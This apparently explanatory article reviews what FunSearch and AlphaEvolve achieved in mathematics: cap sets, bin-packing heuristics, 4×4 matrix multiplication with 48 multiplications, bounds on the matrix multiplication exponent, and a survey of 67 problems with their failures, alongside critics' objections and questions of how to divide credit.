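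Holden (2026) made that resemblance exact in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, which describes a way to turn a suitably symmetric cap set into a larger one by replacing two of its coordinates with four. If the original has *s* points, of which *c* are zero in both of those coordinates, the new set has 4(*s* + *c*) points. For the Hill cap this gives 4(112 + 16) = 512 points, and a change of coordinates turns the result into FunSearch's set. A mathematician could therefore have built the set from the fifty-year-old Hill cap, but apparently nobody had done so before FunSearch.

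The record was also hard for FunSearch to reach. Only four of 140 runs found a 512-point cap set, according to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of reaching the record at least once. If each run drew the typical million samples, the 140 runs drew about 140 million.

### From a finite set to an asymptotic bound

Mathematicians care less about eight dimensions than about how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is

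$$C = \sup_n \; c_n^{1/n},$$

roughly the factor by which the largest set grows with each extra dimension.

Any finite cap set gives a lower bound on *C*, because cap sets can be multiplied. The product of two cap sets contains every combination of a point from the first followed by a point from the second. If three points in the product add up to zero, their first parts do too, and must be identical because they come from a cap set. The same is true of their second parts, so the product has no lines. The product of *k* copies of the Hill cap has $112^k$ points in 6*k* dimensions, so *C* is at least $112^{1/6}$, or about 2.1955.

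By the same calculation, FunSearch's 512-point set gives a bound of only 2.181. That beats the 2.172 from the old 496-point set but not the bound from the much smaller Hill cap, so the eight-dimensional record did not improve the best bound on the capacity by this method.

Better bounds come from merging many products into one set. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, give a simple version. From a cap set *A* they make two larger ones, $A_1$ and $A_2$, each with $|A|^2$ points, chosen so that their products do not interfere. They then lay out *r* blocks of coordinates. One block contains only zeros, every block before it contains a point of $A_1$, and every block after it contains a point of $A_2$. The block of zeros can go in any of *r* places, and the union of all these arrangements is a cap set with

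$$r\,|A|^{2r-2}$$

points. An ordinary product in the same number of dimensions has $|A|^{2r}$, so the union is larger once *r* exceeds $|A|^2$. No single cap set can therefore give the best possible bound through products alone. The gain is minute, though: applied to the record of the time, it would change the 452nd decimal place.

Larger gains require a better list of arrangements, called an admissible set. Each arrangement is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s that specifies which ingredient goes in each block. All the strings have the same number of nonzero digits, but no two have them in the same set of positions. Any three strings must have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two zeros and one nonzero digit. Longer lists give higher bounds. Yves Edel's work in the early 2000s had given a bound of about 2.217. Fred Tyrrell had raised it to 2.2180 with a SAT solver,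 a general program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints.

FunSearch used the same greedy approach here, with a priority function for strings instead of points. It found a complete admissible set of 792 strings of length 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184. To understand the program, the researchers ran the search again with a small penalty for high-priority strings that the skeleton had to reject, hoping to get a more readable version. The new function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and the researchers found that rotating the entries within any group left the admissible set unchanged.

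They then rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. For strings of length 24, this reduced the possibilities from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million. FunSearch then found an admissible set of 237,984 strings, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

More than four-fifths of the total gain (0.0018 out of 0.0022) came after people changed the search. They had found the symmetry in a program that FunSearch produced, so credit for the gain can't be clearly divided between them and FunSearch. But this fits the prediction that people can improve a search's results by posing the problem differently.

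Progress within a run also slowed, as predicted. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, reports figures from the best run on strings of length 15, where a complete set has 3,003 strings. The starting program fell 1,161 strings short. After 840 model calls the gap was 468, and after 88,548 it was 75. Closing the remaining gap took another 1.6 million calls.

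### Comparison with traditional solvers

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a leading SAT-based solver on five admissible sets of increasing size. They split each problem into 1,024 parts and ran the solver on every part for at least 50 hours. Without extra guidance, the solver completed only the smallest set and FunSearch completed the four smallest. With constraints Tyrrell had written by hand, the solver completed three. FunSearch completed all five once the skeleton imposed the symmetry.

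The unguided comparison is fairer because the solver never received the symmetry that led FunSearch to the largest set. The guided results therefore mix the effect of the method with that of a better hint. Alhussein Fawzi, another co-author, told Davis that the team had first tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, directly on the constructions, but that it had not scaled to large problems.

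### Later cap set records

The 512-point set was still the largest known in eight dimensions in November 2026, according to Holden's table. In nine dimensions, FunSearch had only matched the record of 1,082. Holden raised the record to 1,104 by applying the same coordinate replacement to a 236-point set from 1994, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help with the exploration and the code.

The lower bound on the capacity has since risen several times. *X-evolve* (2025), another search guided by a language model, found an admissible set of 1,270,863 strings and reached 2.2203. Eric Naslund then announced a constructive bound of 2.22175. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (November 2026), Lu proved that the capacity exceeds 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's. The proof uses a new recursive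 construction, not evolved programs, but one ingredient of the construction is a set that Lu obtained by deleting a coordinate from FunSearch's 512 points.

All these bounds are far from the best upper bound, about 2.755. FunSearch's gain closed about 0.4% of the gap.

### Online bin packing

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before it sees the next, using as few bins as possible. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the bin where it will leave the least space.

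FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority for the current item. The researchers used two families of tests, OR and Weibull. The OR tests come from a public benchmark library and have bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. The Weibull tests draw item sizes from a bell-like distribution that resembles many real scheduling problems. The search trained on newly generated sets of 120 items for OR and 5,000 items for Weibull. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, which even a program given every item in advance might not reach.

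| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull (5,000 items) | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull (10,000 items) | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull (100,000 items) | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On the OR4 test, if the minimum were 1,000 bins, best fit would use about 49 extra bins and FunSearch's rule about 25. On the Weibull problem, FunSearch beat both standard rules in all ten runs, with an average excess of 0.44% on instances of 10,000 items.

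The evolved rules avoid leaving gaps that no later item can fill. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives in an OR test and can go in a bin with 58 units left or one with 90. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 18, which stays empty because the smallest item is 20. FunSearch's best OR rule gives the first bin a priority of 0.98 and the second 0.99, so the item goes in the second. The rule gives a tight fit a much higher priority only when the item would leave a gap of a few units at most.

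The tests contain new items, and most tests are longer than the training instances, so the rules' performance is not just the result of memorizing the training data. But the item sizes come from the same distributions as in training. The search could tailor its rules to those sizes, while first fit and best fit assume nothing about them. A rule that relies on the smallest item being 20 may lose its advantage when smaller ones arrive. Davis also could not determine whether first fit and best fit were still the best rules available. The results show that FunSearch can adapt a rule to a known workload with few resources, but not that it found a better general rule.

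Programs evolved for mathematical problems may generalize less well to new sizes. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) used an open version of FunSearch on a problem about permutations, for about $10 in model calls. The paper reports that, in practice, programs evolved on fixed instances of a problem tend not to generalize.

### Credit and the case for readable programs

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement over FunSearch was unwarranted. *Technology Review* had reported that Google DeepMind used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics", though the growth rate of cap sets remains unknown. News coverage also emphasised that the mathematician Terence Tao had called the problem a favourite. Davis points out that Tao mainly wanted to know whether cap sets can fill a constant fraction of the grid, which Ellenberg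 and Gijswijt had settled in 2017.

Davis's most substantial objection concerns the model's role. People chose the problem and wrote the skeleton and the evaluator, while the model kept writing new priority functions without being told what they were for. Davis argues that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no chance to use its abilities. He slightly overstates how little the model was told, since the published skeleton opens with the comment that it finds large cap sets, and the prompts follow the skeleton's structure with the other functions removed. The model therefore probably saw the name of the problem, but not the greedy procedure that its function would control. FunSearch's success is weak evidence of the model's grasp of mathematics, but the model's knowledge of code mattered, since random edits did much worse in its place.

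The discovery of the symmetry impressed Davis most, but he gives 99.99% of the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the team's cap set expert. Ellenberg gives the programs more credit. "When I study them, I learn something," he said in the *FunSearch* announcement (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023). The programs are much easier to learn from than a bare list of 237,984 strings, and engineers can also read a bin-packing rule before using it.

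Some programs are less clear. The best rule for the Weibull tests sums several ratios of squared bin capacities to powers of the item size, then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, for no obvious reason. The readable recipe for the 512 points also took a lot of manual work.

Fawzi and Romera Paredes think FunSearch favours solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a very short program can generate them. Davis replies that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by brute force, given an impractically long time. If only shortness mattered, FunSearch should have produced a program like that. The evaluator stopped each cap set program after 30 seconds, so the search selected for programs that were short and fast.

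Davis considered FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, and saw essentially no reason to expect it or any related technique to help with engineering problems. AlphaEvolve's code for Google's data centres has since proved him wrong about engineering. His question about selective reporting remains open, because the FunSearch paper describes four problems on which the method did well and does not say whether the team tried others. Its success rate across problems is therefore unknown.

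## AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithms and later improvements

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The language model rewrote a numerical search program, and that program found the 48 multiplications.

### Why mathematicians count multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications:

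$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})\\
p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

Sums and differences of these products give the four entries of the answer. The top right entry, for example, is $p_1 + p_2$, because the $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$.

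For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, since it saves one multiplication but requires 14 more additions. It helps when the entries are themselves large matrices. Strassen's formulas still work in that case because the *a* factor is always to the left of the *b* factor, and order matters when multiplying matrices. Adding two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a million additions, but multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, so one matrix multiplication takes far more work than 14 matrix additions.

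A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of the schoolbook 64. Applied recursively to *n* × *n* matrices, it takes about $n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.807}$ multiplications. A 4 × 4 algorithm with *r* multiplications takes about $n^{\log_4 r}$ when applied recursively, so going from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent to 2.792. For matrices of size 1,024, which take five levels of recursion, the 48-multiplication algorithm uses about 10% fewer multiplications.

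### Tensor rank

Finding such algorithms by computer requires writing them as lists of numbers. The two input matrices have numbered entries $a_i$ and $b_j$, and the answer has entries $c_k$. The matrix multiplication tensor is a three-dimensional table whose cell $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the product $a_i b_j$ is part of $c_k$, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1. For 4 × 4 matrices it has 4,096 cells.

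A rank-one tensor is a table built from three lists *u*, *v* and *w* by multiplying one number from each. A decomposition writes *T* as a sum of *r* such tables:

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{t=1}^{r} u_t(i)\, v_t(j)\, w_t(k).$$

Each term corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm. The list $u_t$ gives a combination of *a* entries, $v_t$ gives the combination of *b* entries it is multiplied by, and $w_t$ gives the entries of the answer that the product goes into. Strassen's $p_1$, for instance, has *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0) and *v* = (0, 1, 0, −1), and its *w* is (0, 1, 0, 1) because the product contributes to $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$.

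The rank of the tensor is the smallest *r* for which a decomposition exists, so it is also the smallest number of multiplications that an algorithm of this form can use. Any such algorithm can run recursively on blocks, because each product has a combination of *a* entries on the left and a combination of *b* entries on the right. Ranks are hard to determine, and even the rank for 3 × 3 matrices is unknown.

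A decomposition of the 4 × 4 tensor into 48 terms consists of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers that must satisfy 4,096 equations. Solutions are very hard to find, but a computer can check one exactly and instantly.

### What AlphaEvolve evolved

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a working but standard search program to improve. The program filled the lists with random numbers, measured how far their sum was from the true tensor, and reduced the error step by step with Adam, an optimizer commonly used to train neural networks.

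The evaluator ran each candidate program on a set of matrix sizes, starting from several random seeds. The score combined the lowest rank the program reached for each size with the share of seeds that reached it. Rank is always a whole number, so including the share makes the score more gradual. If a change lets the program reach rank 49 from six seeds in ten instead of two, the search can keep that change and build on it.

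Gradient methods produce decimals that nearly solve the equations, but an algorithm has to solve them exactly. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the result. The researchers also asked in the prompt for programs that produce near-integer solutions.

Novikov and colleagues print one set of changes, which took 15 mutations to build up and added about 150 lines. The evolved program:

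- replaces Adam with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the numbers a little at each step;
- starts from smaller random values;
- adds noise to the gradients, to the numbers themselves and to the target tensor, and sometimes replaces values at random;
- penalizes numbers that are far from an integer or half-integer, more heavily as the run goes on;
- penalizes very large numbers, and limits their size with a threshold that rises and falls in cycles of 2,000 steps.

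The starting program had two adjustable settings and the evolved one has 13. Most of these techniques are familiar from training neural networks, and the penalty for straying from half-integers follows the hint in the prompt. Novikov and colleagues call the changes highly non-trivial. That is a fair description of the combination, because someone who knew all these techniques would still have to find out which ones help on this problem and how strongly to apply them.

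### The results

AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. The table shows five of them, along with two sizes where it matched the record. The last column gives the exponent from applying AlphaEvolve's algorithm recursively, which is $3\log r / \log(mnp)$ for an algorithm that multiplies an *m* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *p* matrix using *r* multiplications.

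| Size (*m*, *n*, *p*) | Schoolbook | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6 | 72 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 84 | 66 | 63 | 2.805 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 80 | 62 | 61 | 2.814 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 120 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | 93 | 93 | 2.816 |

Only three of the 14 improved algorithms (the first three in the table) have a lower exponent than Strassen's 2.807. The improvements are also not all independent. A 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side, so the new record of 96 multiplications for size (4, 4, 8) follows from using the 48-multiplication algorithm twice.

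AlphaEvolve matched or beat the record for every size up to 5 × 5. Novikov and colleagues list all of these sizes, which makes the evidence stronger than FunSearch's four chosen successes because the list includes those where AlphaEvolve only matched the record. Most of the results, including the one for 4 × 4, came from the simple starting program. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it, such as randomness in the evaluation function.

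### Was 48 new?

Novikov and colleagues describe their result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. The words "in this setting" matter, because people could already multiply 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's trick from 1968 uses the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2.$$

Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a sum of four products, so it needs the identity twice, for 32 multiplications in all. The products $x_1x_2$ depend only on the rows of the first matrix and the products $y_1y_2$ only on the columns of the second, so the method computes eight of each once and reuses them, which brings the total to 48. But the identity requires $y_2x_2 = x_2y_2$, which is false for matrices in general. The method therefore can't be applied recursively to blocks, and it does not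 correspond to a decomposition of the tensor. Novikov and colleagues mention algorithms of this kind in a footnote.

AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system based on reinforcement learning, found a decomposition with 47 terms in 2022. It works only in the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0. An identity that holds in this field can be off by an even number in ordinary arithmetic, so the result did not settle the question for real or complex matrices.

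The claim to be first also fails because Igor Kaporin published a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex 4 × 4 matrices in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. He found it with nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, without a language model. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is different from his, though. A change of coordinates can give AlphaEvolve's algorithm real coefficients, and Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that this is impossible for Kaporin's.

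### Davis's objections

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm originally used complex numbers even when the input matrices were real. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) estimates that the algorithm needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices.

That objection was a good one for about a month. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave an equivalent algorithm with only rational coefficients. They used the fact that for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

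$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW) = U^{-1}(AB)W.$$

An algorithm for the transformed matrices on the left therefore also yields *AB*, and the transformation can be built into the algorithm's coefficients without adding a multiplication. Dumas and colleagues studied the algorithm's symmetries and found a transformation that removed the complex numbers. They did the same for the 63-multiplication algorithm for size (3, 4, 7). Using the rational 4 × 4 algorithm twice matches the record for (4, 4, 8) without complex numbers. That was the only other record in Novikov and colleagues' main table that relied on them.

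Moran and colleagues later replaced the educated guesses in this work with a systematic procedure that either constructs a rational version or proves that none exists. They also proved that AlphaEvolve's algorithms have no equivalent with integer coefficients, so some division by 2 is unavoidable.

Davis also doubted the result's practical value, and on this point his argument is the stronger one. He compared its exponent of 2.792 with the best theoretical one at the time, about 2.37. This comparison is a little unfair, because the algorithms with the lower exponent are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Strassen's algorithm is a more realistic comparison, but the new one hardly improves on it in practice. The most efficient version by Dumas and colleagues takes about $7n^{2.792}$ operations, including additions. The most efficient version of Strassen's algorithm, published by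 Karstadt and Schwartz in 2017, takes about $5n^{2.807}$. If smaller terms are ignored, the new algorithm needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about seven billion rows.

The 48-multiplication algorithm may be more useful for accuracy. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and fast algorithms tend to accumulate larger rounding errors than the schoolbook method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, transformed the algorithm again to keep these errors small. To their knowledge, the result is the most accurate algorithm whose number of operations grows more slowly than the schoolbook method's cubic rate.

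To help divide the credit, Davis also asked how much human time and computing the results took, and how many attempts were made with different settings. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and finding good ones can take expertise and experiment. The list of matrix sizes answers his worry about unreported failures for this problem, but it doesn't show how much effort the results took.

He was impressed by other things, particularly the range of problems and the drop from millions of samples to thousands. He saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved code in any language other than Python, but the white paper describes edits to a chip design in Verilog, a hardware description language.

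### Later records from random walks

Many of the newer records for small matrices come from flip graphs, a method that also does without a language model. The search starts from a known decomposition and looks for two terms that share a factor. As *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) defines it, a flip rewrites them as follows:

$$a\otimes b\otimes c \;+\; a\otimes b'\otimes c' \;=\; a\otimes b\otimes (c+c') \;+\; a\otimes (b'-b)\otimes c'.$$

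Here ⊗ combines three lists into a rank-one tensor. The two sides are equal, so the algorithm stays correct, and the number of multiplications doesn't change. After many random flips, two terms may share two of their three factors and merge into one, which saves a multiplication. When a walk gets stuck, it can add a term and try another route. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) explains that researchers usually run these walks in the two-element field, where arithmetic is fast, and then try to convert the results to integers.

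In June 2026, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* reported improved ranks for 207 matrix sizes, using flip graphs and a method for building large algorithms from small ones. It also brought the number of known algorithms with a lower exponent than Strassen's to 52. The 207 improvements far outnumber AlphaEvolve's 14, but they include many larger sizes that Novikov and colleagues did not include in their table.

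Each method can also build on the other's results. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used moves that change the size of the matrices, so a walk can start from an algorithm for one size and end at an algorithm for another. Walks from AlphaEvolve's algorithm for size (2, 4, 7) lowered the rank for (3, 4, 6) from 56 to 54, which AlphaEvolve had also reached directly. Other flip-graph searches, in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026), rediscovered known algorithms with simpler coefficients, in many cases only −1, 0 and 1.

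None of this work has reduced the number of multiplications for the 3 × 3 case. In November 2026, researchers were still collecting different ways to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications, as *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) describes.

### How much was ordinary numerical search?

Gradient descent did nearly all of the optimization, if we measure optimization by how far each part of the system narrowed the possibilities. If the real and imaginary parts of the algorithm's 2,304 numbers could each take only the values −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, there would be about 10^3,221 ways to choose them, and almost none would be correct. Gradient descent got from random numbers to a solution, while the outer loop only chose among some thousands of programs.

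The starting program also used gradient descent, so the language model's contribution is the difference between what that program could have found and what the evolved program did find. The cleanest way to measure this would be to carefully tune the starting program's two settings, give it as much compute as the whole AlphaEvolve run used, and see which ranks it reached. The ablations on this task, discussed later, make a related comparison.

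Kaporin, a specialist using a conventional optimizer, reached 48 multiplications for the 4 × 4 case, so neither a language model nor evolution was necessary for that record. AlphaEvolve automated much of the specialist's work of adapting a generic optimizer to a difficult problem, well enough to set records for 14 matrix sizes. People still supplied the starting program, the graded score, the hint about integers and the tensor formulation, without which gradient descent would have had nothing to optimize.

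### AlphaEvolve and the exponent

A later project makes it possible to divide the credit. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent of n that algorithms can approach in the number of operations they use to multiply two n × n matrices as n grows. For about 40 years, all improvements to its upper bound relied on the laser method, a technique for designing algorithms indirectly. The latest versions of the method require solving a large optimization problem. Every valid solution proves a bound on ω, so a computer can score solutions rigorously.

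Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the problem and wrote their own gradient-based optimizer, which could handle about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work. These changes alone lowered the bound by 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimizer, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162.

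People therefore account for about 60% of the gain and AlphaEvolve for 40%. The split depends on the order of work, since AlphaEvolve started from an optimizer that experts had already improved, and later gains are usually harder. The experts might also have found some of AlphaEvolve's 40% with more time. Still, few other results separate human and machine contributions this clearly.

The record lasted about two months. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one by Dupont and colleagues. The proof is part of a release of AI-generated mathematics, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials and does not use the laser method's optimization problem.

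The original argument shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit construction that uses only integer arithmetic, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of the proof that works over every field. On November 24 OpenAI followed with a 111-page, partly machine-checked proof that the exponent ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that if this proof holds, the old conjecture that ω equals 2 is false.

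AlphaEvolve could not have found the 9/4 bound in the project by Dupont and colleagues, however long it ran. Its evaluator scored solutions to the laser method's optimization problem, and the new proof is not a solution to that problem.

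## Results across 67 mathematical problems, failures included

A record on one problem is weak evidence of how often the method works. The best evidence comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory and reported on all of them, including those they attempted only briefly. Two of the four researchers, Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, are university mathematicians, and the other two work at Google DeepMind. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the team started a new problem every day or two for a few months. Preparing one usually took no more than a few hours.

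### What the counts mean

By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems (34%), matched it for 36 (54%) and fell short on the other eight (12%). The AlphaEvolve white paper covered an earlier set of more than 50 problems and reported about 75% matched and 20% improved. The two sets overlap, so they are not independent tests. The larger share of improvements in the later set may only reflect a different mix of problems.

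The results that matched what was already known are of several kinds. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which mathematicians solved long ago, AlphaEvolve produced the correct bell-shaped function within a step or two, and Georgiev and colleagues think the language model recognized the formula. The Thomson problem is to arrange electrons on a sphere so that their energy is as low as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known energies for up to about 50 electrons within an hour and without hints, which required real searching. On Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices, AlphaEvolve matched the known bound but did not find a counterexample, and there may not be one.

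Whether a result counts as an improvement also depends on which record the researchers compare it against. For instance, the white paper's bound for an uncertainty inequality refined a construction that other mathematicians had already beaten.

People who knew the tool chose the 67 problems, with suggestions from colleagues and from an AI literature search, and nearly all the problems require finding an object that a computer can score. The researchers also revised their prompts, gave hints and ran some problems several times. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how likely AlphaEvolve is to improve a result picked at random from a journal, or how likely a single run is to succeed.

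The survey shows that the tool can produce results across many areas of mathematics with little human time. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where they weren't experts. This comparison rests on his estimate, since nobody tested what experts could do with conventional software in the same day or two. Tao warned in the same article that AI's record in mathematics consists of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The survey avoids that problem for one team and one tool by reporting its failures.

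### Kakeya sets and a chain of three AI systems

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. Georgiev and colleagues worked in a finite grid like the one in the cap set problem, but with a prime number *p* of values for each coordinate instead of three. Mathematicians already knew that the smallest Kakeya sets in three dimensions take up about a quarter of the *p*³ points. The researchers wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each program on the size of its sets over many large primes.

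AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and shows that a Kakeya set needs at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For *p* = 101 that is 266,501 of the grid's 1,030,301 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the gain is confined to a remainder that grows no faster than *p* itself.

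The evaluator had tested only some primes, so the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for long mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. For one construction, they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to write a machine-checkable version of the proof in Lean. This worked because the proof was long but elementary, and Lean's library already contained every fact the proof needed.

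In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a construction and Deep Think again produced a proof, but the proof involved elliptic curves and gave the size only up to an error of order $p^{3/2}$. The researchers therefore had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, as they did for a similar result in five dimensions.

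The four-dimensional set was also less new than it looked, because outside one three-dimensional slice of the grid it was the same as a published construction, up to trivial changes of variable. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, although it may have been in the base model's training data. They think conventional experiments could also have found the set, but would have taken a lot of time.

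A proof is worth this much trouble because tests on finite cases can mislead, even when the cases are large. In another problem, the researchers looked for sets of numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets of *N* numbers did slightly better than the best known growth rate, $N^{3/2}$. After analysing the construction, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from *N* being fairly small (about 30,000) and would disappear as *N* grew.

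### Nikodym sets and the effect of a hint

A Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Such sets must be large, so the question is how many points they can leave out. One experiment used a two-dimensional grid over a number system with *q* elements, where *q* is the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ of the $q^2$ points.

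Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. When Georgiev and colleagues repeated the experiment and told it that a set of size $q^2 - q^{3/2} + O(q \log q)$ was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later several that left out the full amount. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, this increases the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

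The hint contained no method. It may have helped because the formula resembled something in the model's training data, since $q^{3/2}$ is a whole number only when $q$ is a square, or because a definite target steered the model away from minor adjustments. The researchers describe only one comparison, so luck may explain part of the difference. But the result fits the earlier prediction that a person can restart a stalled search by making an improbable step more likely.

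In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians improved on it by using simpler surfaces and adding some probabilistic ideas. The resulting construction was also better than the best published one.

Hints mattered on other problems too. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some *n*, and smaller sets are better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets. Earlier researchers had found 110 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle among them. They had guessed that 112 was possible but failed to find such a set in months of trying. Given advice about the likely symmetry and about keeping most points near the edge, AlphaEvolve found one in a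 few days. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, so the 23 improvements are partly due to the prompts.

### A clear failure

In the Erdős discrepancy problem, one writes a sequence of +1s and −1s and adds up the terms at regular intervals, such as every term, every second term or every third term. The running totals must all stay within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the longest possible sequence has 11 terms, for example

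$$+\;-\;-\;+\;-\;+\;+\;-\;-\;+\;+$$

A twelfth term is impossible here. The first 11 terms sum to +1, so the twelfth would have to be −1. But terms 3, 6 and 9 sum to −1, so the twelfth would also have to be +1.

With a limit of 2, the longest sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms without guidance before progress slowed. Georgiev and colleagues then suggested trying sequences that are fully or roughly multiplicative, where term 15, for instance, is the product of terms 3 and 5. With that advice, it reached 380 terms in the same time, about a third of the optimum. They suspect that a hint to use a SAT solver would have helped more, but they had no time to try it.

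The score was the number of valid terms at the start of the sequence, plus a fraction for how close the next term came to fitting. This score was graded, as the method requires, but it may have been misleading. A conflict at term 201 can result from much earlier choices, and changing those choices to leave more room later does not in itself raise the score.

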